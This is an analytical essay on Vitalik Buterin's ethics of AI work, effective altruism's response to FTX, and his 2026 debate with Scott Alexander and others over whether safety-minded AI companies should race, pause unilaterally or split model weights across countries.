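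A LessWrong linkpost to *Galaxy brain resistance* summarises Buterin's two remedies. One is to hold deontological rules, moral rules that stand even when breaking them seems to bring better results, and to let them override slick reasoning. The other is to avoid incentives that would distort one's thinking. For example, an employee with shares in an AI company has a financial reason to find its safety plan convincing. Buterin therefore advises people who want to work on AI safety not to work for a company that is speeding up "frontier fully-autonomous AI capabilities".

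### A job offer, worked out both ways

Suppose a safety researcher gets a job offer from a company she considers dangerous. She estimates that her work would lower the risk of human extinction by 10 in a million if the company acted on it. But she would also help the company move faster and put pressure on its rivals, which she thinks would add 2 in a million to the risk whether or not the company acted on her work. If *q* is the chance that it does, joining lowers the risk by 10*q* − 2 in a million, so she should join if *q* is above 20%. These numbers are invented, and a real researcher would also have to invent most of hers.

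| Chance that the company acts on her work | Change in extinction risk | Expected effect on 8 billion people | Expected effect on forty quadrillion | Buterin's rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18% | Up 0.2 in a million | 1,600 lives lost | 8 billion lives lost | Refuse |
| 22% | Down 0.2 in a million | 1,600 lives saved | 8 billion lives saved | Refuse |
| 90% | Down 7 in a million | 56,000 lives saved | 280 billion lives saved | Refuse |

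Nobody can tell an 18% chance of influencing a company from a 22% chance. Yet the difference decides whether joining is a duty or a serious wrong, and a good salary and interesting colleagues could easily move her guess by four points. Counting future generations makes the result five million times larger, whether positive or negative, so she may feel much more strongly about the decision without understanding it any better.

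The sum also depends on what she would do otherwise. If a job at an independent institute would lower the risk by 0.5 in a million, *q* has to be above 25% for the company to be the better choice, so the 22% estimate no longer favours joining. She might answer that someone else will take the company's job if she doesn't, but if that person would do exactly as much good and harm, her joining makes no difference to the risk. To justify joining, she has to hold the flattering belief that the other candidate would do the same harm but less good.

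Under Buterin's rule, she only has to ask whether the company is speeding up the most advanced autonomous AI. If it is, she refuses. She can answer that question from public information, and she can adopt the rule before anyone offers her money. If her 90% estimate is correct, following the rule means a loss of 56,000 expected lives (last row). That loss is justified only if people who feel so sure of their influence are wrong often enough. Buterin's view of human nature here is plausible, but he has no measurements to support it.

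The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) takes a less absolute position in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. He argues that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a "damn good reason" to continue. This would let the researcher accept at 90% and refuse at 22%, but she would still decide for herself how good her reason is.

### How effective altruists reply

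EA's leaders rejected Bankman-Fried's conduct at once. The Centre for Effective Altruism said in its *Statement on recent events* (2022) that any FTX executives who had defrauded customers had not acted on the movement's principles. In a statement quoted in the Prindle Institute's *FTX, Effective Altruism, and Ends Justifying Means*, MacAskill wrote that clear-thinking effective altruists should strongly oppose the idea that the ends justify the means. Effective altruists can consistently oppose that idea and rank charities by their results, because they can look for the best results among honest options.

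Holden Karnofsky (2022) had published a better defence two months before the collapse, in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*. He argued that maximising anything means sacrificing everything else to it, which is a terrible idea unless one is very sure of having picked the right thing. Effective altruists are not sure, since some think a future with more people is better and others think it is worse. A strict maximiser in one camp would have to treat the other as an enemy. It is also unclear whether utilitarianism requires people to keep promises or to be honest with donors. Even if 80% of utilitarian effective altruists concluded that it does, Karnofsky wrote, the remaining 20% would be enough to make the community unusually dishonest, and everyone else would then gain less from being honest.

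Karnofsky thought that this had mostly not happened, because most effective altruists are reasonable people with mixed values. They take a job with a good mission, give away an unusual amount of money and otherwise live much as they would have anyway. He guessed that they have more integrity than most people, but "despite utilitarianism" rather than because of it. One commenter replied that the stronger pressure is towards moderation, since people want to be liked and to lead normal lives, and that EA risks forgetting why maximising matters. After FTX collapsed, Karnofsky said he would now write the reassuring part quite differently.

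Utilitarians can also accept most of Buterin's advice as the policy with the best results. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that because people's reasoning is biased in their own favour, utilitarianism may itself require them to follow some other morality. But utilitarians would still disagree with Buterin when they became convinced that a particular case was an exception. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, accepted that an act could be right if done in secret but wrong if done openly. Buterin's test rules out such secret exceptions, because nobody would allow an opponent to make them.

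Rules can be as self-serving as stories about the long term, unless people choose them before they know what they will want. Buterin doesn't need a salary from an AI company, so he gives up nothing by following his rule, while a young researcher might give up the best position she will ever be offered. People can also choose the rule that suits them. A researcher who wants to stay at such a company could appeal to loyalty to her colleagues, which is as respectable a principle as not building dangerous things.

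### Ideas, people and institutions

Buterin's criticism applies to some of EA's ideas more than others. It hardly applies to GiveWell's work, because researchers can count bednets and malaria deaths and find out if they were wrong. It is strongest when the stakes are vast, the evidence is thin and the person doing the calculation stands to gain from the answer. Some insiders concede this much. In an EA Forum reply to *A case against strong longtermism*, a defender of strong longtermism granted that people could use it to justify ignoring all sorts of pressing problems. *Notes on dynamism, power, & virtue* (2025), also on the Forum, collects passages by writers who question whether anyone should hand ultimate power to well-intentioned people who answer to nobody.

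Others blame the institutions. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too open to letting AI inherit the future. This fits Buterin's point about incentives, although he has kept more of his sympathy for EA than Williams.

The leaders' condemnation of fraud doesn't address this part of the criticism. Bankman-Fried broke a rule that nearly everyone holds, including the people whose ideas he used, while a researcher who takes a legal job at an AI company and does it honestly breaks only a rule that Buterin proposes. Karnofsky, whose warning about maximising closely resembles Buterin's, went to work at Anthropic in 2025. The two men can agree that lying and stealing are wrong and still disagree about whether a moral rule should also forbid building dangerous AI.

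## The 2026 dispute with Scott Alexander over building superintelligence first

In autumn 2026, Scott Alexander published "Against SURA" on LessWrong. He argued that people who fear AI should not press the most careful AI companies to stop on their own. Buterin answered on 28 November with "Contra Scott on SURA". Both think superintelligence could kill everyone and are open to an internationally agreed pause. They disagree about what careful people should do if governments never agree to one.

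### Alexander's case for keeping careful companies in the race

Alexander coined the name SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", for a view he rejects. According to his definition, which Mowshowitz quotes, SURA holds that companies that take alignment seriously must stop, even if they expect others to keep racing. It also holds that their employees, including those who work on alignment, should quit even if their employer behaves better than its competitors. Under SURA, a country that takes alignment seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if it expects a rival such as China to continue. Alexander says SURA has no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway.

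Alexander's first choice is Plan A, an agreed global pause. *Introducing Plan A*, on his current blog, Astral Codex Ten, describes a version for the United States and China, which don't trust each other. They would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, locate all existing ones, and put them all in secure data centres that each side can audit. Only a few companies can design AI chips, so the supply should be easy to control. China might accept because it is behind and would be better off with an enforced tie.

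Alexander thinks Plan A will probably fail anyway. Humanity would then depend on Plan C, in which safety-minded companies use their lead over rivals to work on alignment. Plan A needs public alarm, informed politicians and technology for checking compliance, while Plan C needs companies full of people who care about alignment. If those people have all quit, colleagues who worry less will decide whether to delay a dangerous release. Alexander also thinks SURA lowers the chance of getting Plan A.

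The argument depends on how likely Plan C is to work, because someone who is very pessimistic about it has little to lose by damaging it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Plan A has a 10% chance of happening, and that humanity survives 90% of the time under Plan A and 50% of the time under Plan C. The overall chance of survival is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 54%. If SURA cuts Plan C's 50% to 40%, it has to raise the chance of Plan A from 10% to 28% to break even, which is a large increase to expect from some resignations. But if alignment during a race is nearly hopeless, so that humanity survives 10% of the time under Plan C and SURA cuts this to 8%, then SURA breaks even by raising the chance of Plan A to about 12%.

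Mowshowitz agrees with what he considers Alexander's strongest point, that Plan A is unlikely and a large share of humanity's chances lies in the fallback. He thinks extreme versions of SURA might do damage, but he expects reasonable ones to help even Plan C on balance, which would mean there is no trade-off to calculate.

The blogger Nicholas Decker sides with Alexander. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) argues that monitoring and delays are expensive, so a company needs a lead and some market power to afford them. In his view, if the leaders paused, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Decker is less worried than Alexander, and sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone in the next three years. Mechanize, the company Buterin had criticised for calling full automation inevitable, sponsored the post. Decker promises that his views are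 independent of his sponsor.

### Buterin's answer

Buterin claims only medium confidence in his reply, and thinks anyone with more is "totally crazy". He starts from two forecasts. In one, AI is for now a revolution on the scale of industrialisation, and something so important shouldn't belong to a small group in one country. In the other, an AI able to destroy the world may be less than three years away, and it is natural to ask why people who believe this are building it at full speed. He summarises Plan C in four steps:

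1. Safety-minded companies race, and widen their lead over the others as much as possible.
2. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves. There may be only one such company by then.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last moment before the other companies catch up.

Buterin grants that Alexander's position makes perfect sense to those who share it. But he compares it with a post by Suhail, an American technology entrepreneur, which he finds openly domineering and jingoistic. To Buterin, Alexander sounds wise and careful by comparison, but the two plans are "basically the exact same thing" in practice. In his reading, both men argue that because powerful AI is dangerous and their own side are the good guys, their side must build it first.

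This is fair to step 1 but not to the later steps. Someone who only wants America to win has no reason to pause at step 2 or to sign a treaty with China, and a treaty is what Alexander wants most. However, companies can carry out only step 1 today. An official in Beijing sees American companies speeding up and hears that they mean well, whichever plan they are following.

Buterin's deeper complaint is that Plan C contradicts Alexander's own essay "Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons", which argues for asymmetric weapons, which favour people who are right. A head start in AI is symmetric by this standard, because more chips and faster research help a company whether or not it is right about alignment. Alexander could reply that only a company that cares about alignment would use its lead to pause, but caring about alignment doesn't help a company gain that lead.

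Buterin also asks what would happen if everyone behaved this way. He expects several laboratories following Plan C would race each other, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). Each would treat a competitor's speed or weaker safeguards as a threat while claiming to protect the public.

### Large and small coalitions

Buterin thinks Alexander's position reflects a wider change among AI intellectuals in the San Francisco Bay Area, from seeking arrangements that people with very different aims could all accept ("large-coalition" thinking) to asking which trusted group should win ("small-coalition" thinking). EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports that he contrasts the current debate with older ideals in technology, such as open-source software and internet protocols that anyone can use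 without permission. He also expects the trusted group to keep shrinking, because secrecy helps protect a lead.

He also objects that, even if Plan C succeeds and nobody dies, people outside the big laboratories' home countries would have no legally binding claim to any of the wealth from AI. The laboratories' plans for sharing that wealth concentrate on people in their own countries.

The diagnosis fits Plan C better than it fits Alexander, who wants China in the agreement and would settle for a small coalition only if the large one failed. He may have kept the same ethics and just concluded that there is little time left.

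Buterin's sympathy for open-weight laboratories, in China and elsewhere, comes from the same concern. He thinks their models reduce the closed companies' advantage and give more people access to defensive tools. American officials think some of these laboratories are stealing. The legal website Lawfare reported in July 2026 that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, had accused the Chinese company Moonshot of covert, large-scale distillation, meaning training a model on a stronger model's answers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions would be "on the table".

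Buterin finds it hard to take the label "distillation attackers" seriously. According to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes news, he pointed to critics who say that Anthropic trained its own model, Claude, on knowledge from the public internet. He said the company's behaviour suggests a system in which "rules are crafted by the strongest". He may be right about the double standard, but a laboratory with a fair complaint about Anthropic can still publish an open-weight model that helps someone attack a hospital.

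### Splitting the weights

Buterin also considers what he would do if he worried more about superintelligence and open weights than he does, but kept the ethics he learned from Alexander. EconoTimes describes his suggestion as a "transparent sandbox" that physically splits a model's weights across jurisdictions. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and it can't run properly without a large part of them. One country might hold the first half of the model's layers and another country the second half. Either country could then stop the model from answering by refusing to cooperate. His earlier hardware lock would let outside bodies stop everyone's AI. Splitting the weights would also make it hard for one party to take the model and use it alone.

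Splitting a model between countries would have practical problems. A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, so the calculation would have to cross the border and back for each one. A country with half the model could try to train a replacement for the other half. The partners would also have to train the model together, since a company that had trained it alone could keep a copy. The biggest difficulty is that governments would have to agree to all this, and Plan C is meant for the case where they don't. Still, two or three willing countries could start without the rest of the world, which isn't possible with a global pause.

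Buterin's advice to employees is milder than SURA. EconoTimes reports that he gives people who think their work is too dangerous three options: quit and speak out, move to work that is entirely for social benefit, or leave the field with dignity. Under SURA as Alexander defines it, stopping and speaking out is the only ethical course, so Buterin doesn't fully hold the view he is defending.

### Ukraine, drug cartels and the doomsday device

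*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of Alexander's reply on X. Alexander says he is all for win-win bargaining, which is why his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. He accepts that those companies might fail to arrange one, but he rejects the idea that the better side should surrender when bargaining fails.

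He offers four analogies. He thinks both American parties lie constantly, but he supports the Democrats as the lesser evil and wouldn't ask their candidates to drop out halfway through a race. He thinks war is evil, but wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. He would like all countries to give up nuclear weapons together, but wouldn't want any country to do it alone while its enemies keep theirs. And he hates Twitter but stays on it, because if good people left, bad people would dominate the public square. He admits that none of the analogies is perfect.

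Ben Pace, a LessWrong writer, thinks they leave out what matters most. In one of his alternatives, Mexican drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government, and a second group arms to do it first, promising to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it stops the cartels, should reward the second group or arrest it too. In another, firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would cause human extinction, and one country builds an arsenal to threaten everyone before a worse country can. In his last example, a safety company starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding and slightly smarter about safety than the competition.

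Pace's analogies fit better in one respect. An AI that its makers can't control is dangerous even if they are the nicer company, whereas a Democratic victory doesn't risk killing everybody, and Ukraine can win without endangering the people it defends. Alexander's closest analogy is the nuclear one, but a country can keep its missiles in their silos for decades, while Plan C ends with the company releasing its AI.

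But the Mexican example includes a government strong enough to arrest both groups. The world could have Plan A if it had such a government. Alexander is asking what to do without one, when the cartels will probably win unless somebody else does. Pace's answer would still be reasonable if the second group were nearly as likely as the cartels to destroy the country. The two men therefore need to compare how dangerous the careful and careless companies' AIs would be, which they can't learn from an analogy.

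### A pause with conditions

A unilateral pause is an option between surrendering and racing. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) accuses Alexander of attacking a weak version of the idea and says Alexander admits this deep in his post. In Irving's version, one leading company announces that it has stopped its largest training runs, and perhaps its smaller research into new capabilities. It moves the staff to alignment and products instead of firing them. If others don't follow, it resumes training.

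This resembles a ceasefire offer more than a surrender. The company can define the pause to fit its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with everyone else, and adapt it as others join. Irving also disputes the game theory in "Against SURA". Companies rarely act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals are doing and why, but a promise that "we will pause if they do" requires managers to do so, even though it may seem easier to get than a pause.

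Irving's plan has a similar weakness, since managers also have to decide when a pause has failed. If they wait too long, they lose their lead, and if they give up after a week, nobody has had time to respond. Even so, the possible loss is much smaller than under SURA as Alexander defines it. Alexander should find the distinction familiar, since Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* makes fun of an opponent who keeps mistaking an agreed pause for a unilateral one.

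### Would the leader stop, and would rivals trust it?

Plan C asks a company to stop when its AI is about to become more powerful than anything before it, but nobody knows how to identify that point in advance, and there would always be a case for one more month of progress. Buterin had already argued in "Galaxy brain resistance" that people who want power for selfish reasons also promise to use it well. He doubts that safety commitments would survive intense competition.

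MEXC reports that Anthropic has dropped a pledge to halt all training and deployment unconditionally if a model's abilities outpaced the company's means of proving it safe. This is some evidence for Buterin, because it shows that a careful company can withdraw a promise before it becomes hard to keep. It doesn't show that Anthropic would never pause, and Alexander himself argues against stopping without regard to what rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026) provides a little evidence for the other side in *AI #197*, noting that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has set out what AI legislation should include and described steps the company has already taken on its own.

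Trust becomes harder with more companies. If three careful companies agree to pause, and each independently has an 80% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all three do is only about half (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Each company can work this out, which gives it a reason to break the agreement first. A single leader wouldn't have this problem, but it would have the kind of unchecked power that Buterin fears most. Companies could reduce the problem by letting each other inspect their data centres, as governments would under Plan A, but they would have to give up some of the secrecy that protects their lead.

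### How long is the lead?

In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026) thinks Anthropic is already following something like Plan C. CA23 describes the company as racing to build the most capable AI it can control, and says it would then spend its lead on alignment research. CA23 estimates that the lead would be less than a month. CA23 also credits Anthropic with probably improving some of its competitors' safety practices, which it could hardly have done from outside the industry.

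Open-weight models are further behind. In "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. In "Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber" (October 2026), Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months in hacking ability. The two estimates measure different things, and Epoch AI published its own before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out.

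The figures support Alexander's argument in that closed companies do have a lead over open-weight ones, and that lead may be longer in an area where misuse is especially dangerous. They also support Buterin's, because three months would give Plan C very little time to solve a problem that researchers have worked on for over two decades, even with a powerful AI to help.

Neither figure measures the lead that matters most for Plan C, that of careful companies over careless ones. The nearest careless company may keep its weights closed too and be only weeks behind. Raschka compared public models, so the true gap would be longer if a company had a stronger model it hadn't released. A lag in months also doesn't determine how long a pause could last. If followers learn partly by distilling the leaders' models, they might slow down once the leaders stop releasing new ones. But if AI speeds up research,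 followers could make the same progress in less time.

### Do open weights help defenders more than attackers?

Buterin's case for open weights conflicts with his own test. An open-weight model is a symmetric weapon, since a criminal can download it as easily as a hospital can, and its makers can't take it back. The hospital has to fix every flaw, often in old equipment that it has to keep running, because an attacker needs to find only one. Mowshowitz warns that AI will gain unexpected new abilities, and that the consequences could be worse if closed American models had no large lead.

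Open weights make it harder for one company to dominate everyone else, which Buterin values for its own sake. But this is a different benefit from making defence stronger than attack, and d/acc is meant to provide both. Some defences, such as better air filters, don't require giving everyone the most capable model. The choice is harder for cyber defence, because a model that is good at finding flaws helps both people who want to fix them and people who want to exploit them.

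The six or seven months in Epoch AI's estimate could give defenders time to repair their software before attackers get an open model of similar ability, but only if the closed companies give those defenders access to their models. A hospital in a country without access would have to wait for the open model, which attackers could download the same day.
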